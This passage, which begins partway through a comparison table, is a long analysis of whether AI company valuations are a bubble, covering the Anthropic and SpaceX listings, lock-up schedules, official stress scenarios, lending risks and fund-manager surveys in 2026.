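|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | about 7% of national income, railways only | under 5% of US GDP, all technology | nearly 5% of US GDP, all technology |
| Venture capital | none | about 1% of US GDP | about 2% of US GDP |
| Profits | good on the established lines | high at suppliers, rare at start-ups | very high at suppliers, mixed at developers |
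| Main source of money | shares, paid for in stages | shares and heavy borrowing | profits and shares, with growing debt |
| Listings | hundreds of new companies | many, mostly small | few, some enormous |

### The view that AI is in a bubble

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings argued in the New York Times in October 2025 that AI was more likely than not in a bubble. In an update the month after SpaceX listed, they thought the gap between spending and profits had widened. Companies write off much of their AI equipment over five to seven years. If the equipment hasn't earned enough by then, Bernstein and Cummings expect investors to lower their estimates of future profits and share prices to fall. They don't claim to know when this will happen, and the market had risen 10% since their first article.

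The investor Paul Kedrosky put AI data-centre spending at about 1.2% of US GDP in mid-2025, already above the roughly 1% that telecom spending reached at its peak. He argued that AI combines the ingredients of earlier bubbles: property, a new technology, easy credit and government support. He also worries that companies keep debt off their own accounts by building data centres through separate legal entities. His argument applies mainly to the builders and their lenders, and only indirectly to the valuations of AI developers, which need the builders to keep raising money.

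*‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, said in January 2026 that there was no AI bubble, but by November put the chance that one already existed at 70%. The signs he looks for are high prices, beliefs typical of bubbles, new money flowing in and companies selling shares. The last sign had been missing because American companies were buying back their own shares.

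In the year to 12 November 2026, companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares, but $2.2 trillion of that was SpaceX, which Lamont counts at its full market value. Net issuance was 3.1% of the market's value with SpaceX and about 0.25% without it. Companies may also have sold shares to pay for data centres, which needn't mean their managers thought the price was too high. Lamont said they could have had both reasons for selling.

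The economist Paul Krugman's *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) compares the value of all US shares with GDP and finds that, at the end of September, the ratio was well above its dot-com peak. Krugman accepts that AI could raise profits, but doubts that today's leading companies will earn them, since cheap open-weight models compete with theirs. He is less confident that this is a bubble than he was about housing in the 2000s. Many American companies also earn much of their profit abroad, which makes the ratio higher than the domestic economy alone would justify.

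Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge estimated a 97% chance of an AI bubble in September 2026. They used a language model to score 468,000 articles on financial markets from 170 years of The Economist (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). The same method gave a 94% chance before the dot-com crash. But 97% was the highest of several estimates, and the economists found that journalists often warn of bubbles that never burst (The Intellectualist, 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). The method measures how worried journalists are, so it isn't independent of the public debate about AI.

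### The view that it is not

Defenders point out that profits have grown along with prices. According to Dubach, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, noted that technology companies have profit margins above 25%, compared with 5% to 8% for the rest of the S&P 500. *AI Bubble* (2026) quotes Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, as saying he saw no AI bubble "by any imagination". BlackRock also invests in OpenAI and in data centres.

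Dubach also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add $35 trillion to the value of companies, of which share prices already included about $24 trillion. By that estimate, prices are not too high, but they already include more than two thirds of the possible gain. If AI added a third less value than estimated, today's buyers would have hardly any gain left.

This view is most convincing for suppliers such as Nvidia, which earn large profits now. It is harder to apply to the developers, whose valuations depend on profits expected years from now. The suppliers' profits also come partly from the developers' spending, so their high margins will not last if developers can't earn enough to keep buying. The developers' falling revenue multiples make it unlikely that investors have ignored the companies' results, but they don't rule out a bubble.

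### The view that a bubble can be useful

The economist Carlota Perez argued in a 2002 book that each technological revolution begins with a period of speculation. In her account, investors build far more than they can profit from and many lose their money in a crash, but the economy later benefits from the infrastructure. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, distinguishes productive bubbles from wasteful ones by whether the money pays for something useful and whether it comes from shareholders or banks, since bank failures can damage the whole economy.

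In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called AI an "industrial bubble" and compared it with the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, when many investors lost money but some companies developed life-saving drugs. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, estimated that investors might waste $1 trillion on AI but that the technology would create ten times as much value. Both men's companies have invested heavily in AI.

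Railways are a good example of a bubble that left useful infrastructure behind. Britain had about 2,000 miles of track in 1843 and more than 6,000 by 1850, and people used much of it for over a century. Fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s was also still in place when internet traffic grew enough to need it.

AI chips lose their value much faster than cables. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, of which $80 billion is for equipment that lasts six years. If demand collapses and the data centre stands idle for three years, half of the equipment's useful life, worth $40 billion, is lost. A cable that lasts 30 years would lose only a tenth of its life in that time. Chips can run for longer than six years, but newer ones do the same work with less electricity, so old ones may not be worth running.

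AI chips have been far busier than dot-com fibre was, so idle capacity is not the current problem. A crash could make computing cheap for a few years and allow universities and small companies to do work they can't afford now. The buildings, power lines and grid connections would last longer than the chips.

Knowledge would probably be the most lasting result. Models become outdated quickly, but much of what their makers learned stays useful. Researchers who have learned to train large models can take their skills to other employers, anyone can use published methods, and open-weight models remain available even if their makers fail. This knowledge is easy to copy, so most of its value may go to people who did not pay for it. The argument that a bubble is useful is therefore about society's gains, and it gives an investor who bought Anthropic shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation no reason to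 think the price was fair.

### How much a few past cases can show

The ECB economists name three technological booms that ended in a crash: railways, electricity and radio, and the internet. Even if only half of such booms crashed, three in a row would do so one time in eight. The list is also biased, because people remember the booms that crashed and rarely call the others bubbles. Greenwood and colleagues avoided this bias by first selecting every large price rise and then checking what followed, and found that nearly half did not crash.

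In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026), a fund manager known for warning about bubbles, studied more than 300 cases in which the price of a whole class of assets rose far above its long-term trend. He found a few exceptions in which the higher prices were justified, including oil after 1970 and Indian shares, and expects the American stock market to return to its trend. But most of the cases he studied did not involve a new technology that could change how fast the economy grows, so they may be of little use for judging AI.

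Past booms are better evidence of what can happen than of how likely it is. They show that a technology can succeed while most of its early investors lose money, and that prices can keep rising for years after sensible people call them too high. They can't show what Anthropic or OpenAI is worth, because no earlier company combined revenue growth this fast with fixed costs this large.

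## The first stock market listings as a test of private prices

An IPO tests the price a company's private investors paid by letting outsiders judge it. The company must first publish its accounts, and buyers can sue if those accounts are false. Anyone can then buy the shares. Investors who think the price is too high can also sell the shares short and so push it down, whereas in a private round they could only decline to take part.

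Before public trading begins, a company and its banks set the offer price, at which the company sells its shares in the IPO. They first ask large investors how much they would buy, and they usually set the price low. By Ritter's count, American IPOs since 1980 have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day. Prices in later trading are a better test of private valuations, especially once early holders are free to sell.

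### WeWork's failed listing

A private valuation can fail the test before any shares trade. In January 2019 SoftBank invested in the office-rental company WeWork at a headline valuation of $47 billion. WeWork took buildings on long leases, refitted them and rented out desks and offices for much shorter periods. Its prospectus, published that August, showed that it had lost about $900 million in six months on revenue of $1.5 billion. It owed about $47 billion in future rent, while its customers had committed to pay it about $4 billion. It had also leased buildings that its founder, Adam Neumann, partly owned.

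Large investors refused to pay close to $47 billion. Press reports put the banks' revised valuations at $15 billion to $20 billion, then as low as $10 billion. Neumann stepped down, and on 30 September WeWork withdrew the offering. SoftBank rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion. WeWork went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. Saudi Arabia's PIF and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala shared in the losses through SoftBank's first Vision Fund. Hancock called WeWork the fund's most notable misstep.

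Anthropic has a similar mismatch, with computing contracts that run until 2045 and customers, most of whom can leave at any time. But WeWork lost about 59 cents for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was about 4 cents per dollar. SoftBank had set WeWork's price largely by itself, whereas many unconnected investors bought into Anthropic's rounds.

### CoreWeave, Cerebras and the Chinese developers

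CoreWeave listed in March 2025 at $40 a share, below the $47 to $55 it had sought. This valued the company at about $23 billion including staff options, roughly the price of a private share sale a few months earlier. The shares reached about $187 in June and had fallen by more than half by December. Compared with the public share price, the private valuation looked fair in March, far too low in June and still low at the end of the year.

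The AI chipmaker Cerebras listed in the spring of 2026. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that Cerebras shares had fallen sharply even before technology shares dropped after the November elections.

Two Chinese developers of AI models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. Both offer prices valued the companies above their last private rounds. Zhipu's shares rose 13% on the first day and MiniMax's more than doubled. By late February, according to press reports, both were trading at several times their offer prices. MiniMax was worth more than $30 billion, although its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was only about $53 million. Stock market investors can be more optimistic than private ones, so a rise after listing doesn't prove that the private price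 was reasonable.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, sold $75 billion of shares in June 2026 at $135 each. Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $150 and peaked near $176. They closed at $161.11, valuing the company at about $2.1 trillion, according to HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026).

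SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its IPO offer price. That was 42% more than the $1.25 trillion reported in the press in February for SpaceX and xAI combined, or 36% more excluding the money raised in the IPO.

This is weak evidence about AI valuations. xAI made up only a fifth of the combined value in February, and SpaceX's buyers were also paying for rockets and satellite internet, so nobody can tell from the share price what they thought xAI was worth. The June close also came before the autumn fall in AI shares.

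### Anthropic

Anthropic's listing is a much cleaner test. The company first proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, then sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion. Its banks used their option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50. The Nasdaq Composite was up 1.5% that morning, but the main US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows by the end of the day. Anthropic closed at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

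The May private round offers a comparison. Investors then paid $589.01 a share, or $58.90 after the later ten-for-one split.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Against the offer price | Against the May round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | – | +41% |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | +89% |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | +17% | +65% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% | +50% |
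| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | –11% | +25% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | +81% |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | +50% | +111% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% | +94% |

The low and the 30 November close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of reports by CNBC and others. The December prices come from TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌*.

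Even at its lowest, the share price was a quarter above what private investors had paid in May. The company's valuation rose by more than its share price, up 55% from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, because the second figure includes newly issued shares. In early November, before the banks set the offer price, Fidelity valued its stake at 40% above the May price, which works out at about $82 a share, within a dollar or so of the offer price.

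Anthropic's outstanding shares gained about $670 billion in value between the low and the 4 December high, though the company published no new accounts in that time. AiSeek links the rebound partly to rumours that Anthropic would announce a discovery about post-quantum encryption, which protects data against future quantum computers. Trading has supported the May price so far, but two weeks is too short to settle whether the company is worth $1 trillion or $2 trillion.

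### Few shares for sale

Anthropic's IPO covered about 8.4% of its outstanding shares, and SpaceX's about 4%. A supply this small lets optimists set the price, as in Hong and colleagues' model. Short selling is also harder, because holders under a lock-up usually can't lend their shares. Doubters therefore have less influence on the price in the first weeks than they will later.

Lock-ups traditionally end all at once, 180 days after a listing, but Anthropic is releasing its holders in stages. The table uses figures from its final prospectus, as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

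| Date | Shares that may newly be sold | Running total | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | 1,127 million from the IPO, up to 315 million from staff | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| 15 December | up to 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| 5 January | up to 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| 19 January | up to 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| 2 February | up to 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
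| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | about 1.7 billion | about 4.5 billion | 33% |

Directors, staff and former staff, but not the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Further releases follow each set of quarterly results until every holder is free to sell. In the same article, the venture investor Jack Selby warned that these later releases could add to a wider fall in the market.

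Investors know in advance when a lock-up ends, so those who expect a fall can sell beforehand, and the price should already allow for the extra shares. It seems to do so only partly. In a 2001 article, Laura Field and Gordon Hanka examined 1,948 lock-ups and found that share prices fell by about 1.5% more than the market over the three days around the end of a lock-up. The fall was much larger for companies with venture capital backing. CoreWeave lost about a third of its value over two days in August 2025, when its lock-up was about to end, but it had also just reported a larger loss than investors expected.

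Michael Kramer argued in the MarketWatch article that the extra supply could push Anthropic's price down over the next year. The shares rose by about 30% in the two weeks after the article appeared, but that doesn't refute his argument, because the first staged release is not until 15 December.

### Small investors, suppliers and index funds

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO for small investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. That could be about $16 billion of shares before the banks' option. Many small investors want to own a famous company and have little time to study a long prospectus. Francesca Cornelli, David Goldreich and Alexander Ljungqvist (2006) studied European markets in which small investors could trade shares before an IPO. When those investors paid very high prices, the shares also traded high just after listing,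 then tended to fall over the following year. Before Anthropic listed, trading of this kind pointed to a gain of about 27%, according to Dina (2026) in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*.

Seven of Anthropic's business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the $83 offer price, in a private sale alongside the public offering. They supplied 22% of the $119.5 billion that investors paid in the two sales. All seven stand to gain if Anthropic can afford more chips or cloud services, so the price they paid is poor evidence of what an unconnected investor would pay.

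Index funds buy the shares in an index in fixed proportions, whatever the price. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on that exchange, on 21 December, a month after it listed. New companies used to wait about three months, but Nasdaq shortened the wait for very large ones in 2026, and SpaceX has already joined. Investment products worth more than $800 billion follow the index, according to *Nach dem Rekord-Börsengang* (2026), a German news report. If Anthropic made up 1% of the index, these products would have to buy about $8 billion of its shares, or 6% of the shares sold in the IPO, valued at the 4 December price.

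Other investors can buy first and sell to the index funds later, so some of the rise since late November may reflect this expected demand. Through index funds, many 401(k) retirement plans will also hold Anthropic shares, though their members never decided that the price was right, as Revell (2026) noted in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. But index funds often lend out their shares, which makes short selling easier. Their arrival may therefore raise the price at first and later help short sellers bring it down.

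### How IPOs perform over the following years

Ritter compared 1,526 American companies that listed between 1975 and 1984 with similar companies already listed. Investors who bought at the end of the first day and held for three years earned an average of 34%, against 62% for the comparison group. The youngest companies and those that listed in busy years did worse than average. In 1995 he and Tim Loughran extended the study to 4,753 IPOs from 1970 to 1990. The new companies returned 5% a year over five years, compared with 12% for listed companies of the same size.

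These averages may be a poor guide to companies as large as Anthropic. In 1997 Alon Brav and Paul Gompers found that the poor returns came mainly from small companies without venture capital backing, while venture-backed companies did not lag significantly. The gap between the two groups shrank when they gave large companies more weight. Anthropic and SpaceX had well-known investors and very large sales, so the general pattern of disappointing IPOs applies to them only weakly.

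Facebook is a closer comparison, though only a single case. It listed at $38 a share in May 2012, fell below $18 by September as lock-ups began to end, and was back above $38 in August 2013. Its shares later rose to many times the offer price, so the share price four months after listing was a very poor test of Facebook's private valuation.

### Who has gained so far

Most of the gains are unrealized. The table shows the split-adjusted prices that different buyers paid for Anthropic shares, and what each dollar they invested was worth on 4 December, at $114.44 a share.

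| When they bought | Buyers included | Price per share | Value of $1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, FTX bankruptcy sale | Mubadala | $3.00 | $38 |
| March 2025 | Fidelity | $5.61 | $20 |
| September 2025 | QIA | about $14.10 | $8 |
| February 2026 | GIC, MGX | about $25.90 | $4.40 |
| May 2026 | MGX, Temasek | $58.90 | $1.94 |
| November 2026, IPO | Small investors, suppliers, funds | $83.00 | $1.38 |
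| 19 November, first trade | Anyone | $111.50 | $1.03 |

The shares Mubadala bought for $500 million would be worth about $19 billion if it has kept them all. FTX's creditors missed all of this gain. An investor who bought at the first trade and sold at the next day's close lost 21%.

When trading began, Amazon owned nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, Dina reported from Bloomberg. Each stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the December price, though each company had invested about $13 billion before the IPO.

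Gulf investors in SpaceX have also done well on paper. The SpaceX shares that HUMAIN received for its $3 billion xAI stake were probably worth about $5 billion at the first day's close. Two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, had invested in SpaceX itself when it was worth well under $150 billion. Hancock also lists the earlier xAI investors, including Saudi prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding. No public record shows whether any of these holders has sold.

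Existing Anthropic holders sold only 23.6 million shares in the IPO, for about $2 billion. Existing shareholders in SpaceX and Cerebras sold none in those companies' IPOs, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's current and former staff could have raised about $30 billion on the first day by selling the 10% of their holdings they were allowed to, at the closing price. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but it is unknown how many came from staff. The 10% limit implies that current and former staff hold about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, worth some $360 billion at the December price before taxes and the cost of exercising options.

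Anthropic itself gained the most cash, about $117.6 billion before fees from the two share sales. That would cover its computing contracts for the twelve months from September 2026 one and a half times over.

### OpenAI's plan to list

OpenAI has not yet listed, so the stock market has not tested its private valuation. The company announced on 8 June that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its S-1 but had not decided when to list, according to AllMind. It now plans to list in 2027. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, although OpenAI was still looking for buyers for part of its own private round.

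In the meantime, investors can use Anthropic's share price as a benchmark for OpenAI. At $114.44, Anthropic was worth about $2.1 trillion, counting all the shares that staff and others have a right to receive, or about 25 times its October run-rate revenue. At the offer price, its multiple was almost the same as OpenAI's, which is about 18 on the same gross basis. Either stock market investors expect more from Anthropic or they are paying too much for it. OpenAI's prospectus, with its first full public accounts, should make it easier to tell which.

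## Official stress scenarios and investor surveys

Anthropic's shares were trading well above the May price two weeks after the listing. Central banks and international bodies have studied what would happen if AI shares instead fell sharply. In these stress scenarios, economists assume a shock, such as a halving of share prices, and estimate who would lose money and how much the economy would suffer. Because the economists choose the shock, the scenarios do not show how likely it is.

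### Estimates of the damage

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist who was the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until August 2025, published an estimate in The Economist that October. The IMF included its own scenario in its January 2026 forecast for the world economy. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, included an "AI correction" in its 2025 stress tests, and the press reported the result.

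| Estimate | Fall assumed | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath | US shares fall as far as in the dot-com crash | over $20 trillion for American households, over $15 trillion for foreign investors |
| IMF | a moderate fall in AI shares, with credit harder to get | 0.4 percentage points off world growth in 2026 |
| Norway's fund | optimism about AI collapses and shares fall widely | about 35% of the fund's value |

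Gopinath's figure is for lost wealth, while the IMF's is for lost output. The world produces well over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so the IMF's 0.4% is about half a trillion dollars. A huge loss of wealth can go with a much smaller loss of output because people who lose $100,000 on their shares usually cut their spending by only a few thousand dollars a year.

Gopinath estimated what would happen if the shares people own now fell as much as shares did after 2000. She expected the fall to cut the growth of American consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by about two points, before counting any drop in investment. American households spend about $20 trillion a year and would lose about $20 trillion of wealth in this scenario, so she was assuming that they spend roughly 3.5 cents less for each dollar they lose. If they spent 2 cents less, the total cut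 in spending would be $400 billion, and if they spent 5 cents less, it would be $1 trillion.

Gopinath's $20 trillion estimate covers the whole stock market, and many listed companies have little to do with AI. Seven large technology companies make up more than 35% of the S&P 500, up from 12% ten years ago, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IMF's October findings. If those seven lost half their value and every other share kept its price, the index would fall by about 18%, compared with 49% between 2000 and 2002. A crash confined to AI would therefore cost much less than $20 trillion, though crashes usually spread to other industries.

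Norway's fund describes a shock, assumes a price change for each kind of asset and applies it to what the fund owns. It keeps about 70% of its money in shares and most of the rest in bonds. A 35% loss therefore implies that its shares would fall by about half if its other assets held their value. But bonds may fall too. In its April 2026 stability report, the IMF pointed out that shares and long-term government bonds had fallen together in Japan, the euro area, Britain and the United States. If the fund's other assets also lost 10%, its total loss would be 38%.

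### A year of warnings

Officials began warning about prices well before the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) put the prices of risky assets well above its valuation models' estimates. The same month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to Britain's financial system, said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. AI-related shares still rose by roughly a quarter by July 2026.

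The Bank of England has kept up its warnings. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reported that its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned of AI market shocks around the start of October. In November, after AI shares had fallen sharply, the Bank still thought prices were high on some measures, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*. Regulators have reason to warn early because people blame them for missing a crash but forget their warnings about crashes that never come.

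### How a fall would spread

A fall in share prices would first reach the wider economy through household spending and company investment. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, studied investment in its annual report. The five largest cloud companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026). Its economists modelled this spending as a contest in which each company believes only a few will win most of the market.

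A simple contest shows how sensible companies can overspend as a group. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion in profits, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each does best by spending $160 billion if the others do the same, so together they spend $800 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $600 billion, they lose $200 billion together. With only two companies, each would have spent $250 billion, and together they would still have gained $100 billion from the smaller market.

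The BIS warns that disappointing returns could cause a sudden loss of funding and then a long slump in investment. It lists the canal boom of the 1830s, the railways of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in recession. Like other lists of famous booms, this one omits those that ended without major disruption. The BIS also worries about the engineering and construction firms that build data centres, which have weaker finances than the cloud companies that hire them.

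Foreigners would share the losses. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a senior IMF official quoted by 金融界, said that the rest of the world's exposure to American assets, especially AI assets, had never been higher. The IMF expects Asia to suffer most outside the United States, and Britain and the euro area to suffer less. Asian companies make many of the chips and much of the other equipment in AI data centres, so the region would lose export orders as well as money on its investments.

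Higher interest rates could start the fall or make it worse. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) point out in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that higher government bond yields reduce the value of future profits. For example, if profits grow by 3% a year forever, shares lose an eighth of their value when investors raise the return they want from 10% to 11%. Governments also have less room to help than after the dot-com crash. The US central bank cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, while in late 2026 major central banks were raising rates to contain inflation.

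The ECB judged in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but that losses could reach them through hedge funds, private lenders and other non-banks. American banks' loans to non-banks grew by 18% this year and their exposure to private equity and private credit by 30%, according to *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), an article on the Marxist World Socialist Web Site that quotes the IMF at length.

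The IMF tested the world's banks against a further rise in bond yields and an AI-led correction. The banking system as a whole would keep enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. But banks with 22% of global bank assets would end up below regulators' limits, up from 18% in the test a year earlier. The 22% includes the effect of higher bond yields, so it is not an estimate of what a fall in AI shares alone would do.

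Private lending funds are harder to test because they disclose less. Many have promised to lend to companies on demand. Vamvakidis and Wu expect companies to draw on this credit in a downturn, just when the funds are short of cash, which would leave less for the companies that need it most. In December 2025 the Bank of England began an exercise with private equity and private credit firms to find out how they would behave in a severe global downturn.

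The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concluded that trouble in one market was more likely to spread to others. Yet it found that little had spread during the autumn's repeated swings in expectations about AI profits. When hedge funds with borrowed money sold French government bonds, French yields rose but other countries' bonds moved little. This offers only some reassurance, because the autumn's falls were far smaller than the ones in the scenarios.

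### Shares bought with cash and assets bought with debt

A fall in share prices does more harm when the owners have borrowed. An investor who buys $100 of shares with cash loses $40 if the price drops by 40%, but nobody can force them to sell.

Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $30 of their own money and $70 from a lender, who requires the investor's stake to be at least a quarter of the shares' value. If the price falls 10%, the shares are worth $90 and the stake is $20, or 22%. The investor has to sell $10 of shares and use the money to repay part of the loan. If thousands of borrowers do this on the same day, their selling lowers the price again and forces more sales. If the price instead drops 40% before anyone can sell, the shares are worth $60, so the investor has lost everything and the lender is short by $10.

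The dot-com crash and the financial crisis that began in 2007 show the difference that borrowing makes. Shares on the Nasdaq lost about $5 trillion in value between 2000 and 2002, but investors had bought most of them without borrowing, and American output fell by less than 1%. Home loans to people with weak credit totaled only about $1.3 trillion in 2007, but banks and funds had borrowed heavily to hold these and other housing debts, and output fell by about 4% in the recession that followed.

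OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their money by selling shares, while companies that build data centres have borrowed heavily. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023 and found about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If both sums paid for the same assets, those assets could lose almost a third of their value before the lenders lost anything.

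That cushion is weaker than it looks because the lenders are counting on the promised revenue. If a developer can't pay, its shares and the data centres built for it lose value together. The IMF also says that hedge funds and small investors who have borrowed to buy AI shares could be forced to sell. It wants regulators to make banks hold more capital against lending to AI and private credit, and to limit how much of this lending each bank can do.

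### Who would lose first

The purchase prices of Anthropic shares show which investors would lose money first. The table starts from the 4 December price of $114.44.

| Buyers of Anthropic shares | Fall that would wipe out their gain |
|---|---|
| Anyone at the first trade, November 2026 | 3% |
| IPO buyers, including small investors | 27% |
| Private investors in May 2026, including MGX and Temasek | 49% |
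| Private investors in February 2026, including GIC and MGX | 77% |
| QIA and others, September 2025 | 88% |
| Fidelity, March 2025 | 95% |
| Mubadala, from the FTX bankruptcy, 2024 | 97% |

A 78% fall, as large as the Nasdaq's after 2000, would leave everyone who bought from February 2026 onwards with a loss. Each share would lose about $89, but for investors who bought earlier, that would come entirely out of unrealized gains.

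A fall in Anthropic's share price would probably hurt its staff most. They hold shares and rights worth about $360 billion before taxes. For many of them, these holdings are most of their wealth, and lock-ups keep them from selling much of it for months. An option to buy at $60 is worthless to someone who has to use it when the share price is $50. Tax can add to the loss. After the dot-com crash, some American employees who had exercised options and kept the shares owed tax on gains that had already disappeared.

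At a still-private company such as OpenAI, staff may also rank behind investors who hold a liquidation preference. If a company fails outright, lenders and suppliers come before every shareholder. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing, so its suppliers could have very large claims.

State funds can absorb these losses more easily than individuals can. If Mubadala has kept all its Anthropic shares, they would be worth about $19 billion, or 5% of its assets at the end of 2025. A 78% fall in their value would cost it about 4% of those assets. MGX has a far larger share of its money in AI. Citizens of the Gulf states would have no say in the outcome, and would notice the losses mainly if their governments had smaller reserves to draw on when oil income fell.

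Norway's fund owns no private AI shares, but Norwegians depend on it more directly. A fiscal rule lets the government spend an average of about 3% of the fund a year, or about $60 billion from a $2 trillion fund. After a 35% loss, 3% would be $39 billion. The loss would equal about $125,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The rule lets governments spread cuts over several years, so a brief fall in prices would do little harm to public services.

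Pension and index savers would lose mainly through the large listed companies, since their stakes in AI developers are small. An American with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has at least $35,000 of it in the seven big technology companies. Someone thirty years from retirement can wait for a recovery, but someone who retires the month after a crash has to sell at the low price. Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers might all sell at once, because they have bought more assets that are hard to sell and rely on the same few asset managers.

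The richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold, so they would bear most of the direct loss from a fall in share prices. Other people would lose through their jobs if the rich spent less and companies stopped building.

Lenders come last in this order, but their risks differ. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large cloud companies will sell more than $305 billion of bonds for AI this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These borrowers have large profits from other businesses and would probably repay. A lender to a data centre whose only tenant is an AI developer depends on that developer, or on finding another tenant in a market with too much space.

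### What fund managers say about a bubble

Bank of America surveys fund managers, usually fewer than 200, every month about their views on the markets. In October 2025, 54% said that AI shares were in a bubble and 38% said they were not, according to press reports. In November, 53% said they were in a bubble. The one-point drop is too small to show a change in opinion, since even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

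The rise in managers' worry about spending was clearer. In November 2025, 45% named an AI bubble as the largest risk to markets, up from 33% a month earlier. That month, for the first time in about twenty years, more managers thought companies were investing too much than too little. The gap was 20 percentage points, and by February 2026 it had widened to about 35. These surveys predate the autumn 2026 sell-off and Anthropic's listing, so they are a poor guide to what fund managers think now.

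Yet in October 2025 the same managers held more shares than usual, and they had cut their cash to 3.8% of their portfolios. A manager can believe that AI shares are in a bubble and still expect to make money from them. For example, a manager who sees a 30% chance that they fall by 40% over the next year and a 70% chance that they rise by 25% would expect an average gain of 5.5%.

Managers also have to worry about clients, who compare them with an index. If the seven big technology companies rise by 30% in a year while other shares stay flat, a fund that owns none of them lags the S&P 500 by more than ten percentage points. Clients may leave long before a manager who avoided these shares turns out to be right. The survey also doesn't define "bubble", so some who answer yes may only mean that prices are high.

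Professional investors behaved the same way in the dot-com boom. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel (2004) examined hedge funds' shareholdings between 1998 and 2000 and found that the funds profited from the bubble instead of betting against it. The funds bought technology shares heavily, then sold many of them before the prices of those particular shares collapsed.

Even famous investors struggle to get out in time. Julian Robertson refused to buy technology shares at what he considered absurd prices, lost many of his clients, and closed his Tiger funds in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. George Soros's Quantum Fund had bought into the boom and was down about a fifth for the year by the end of April.
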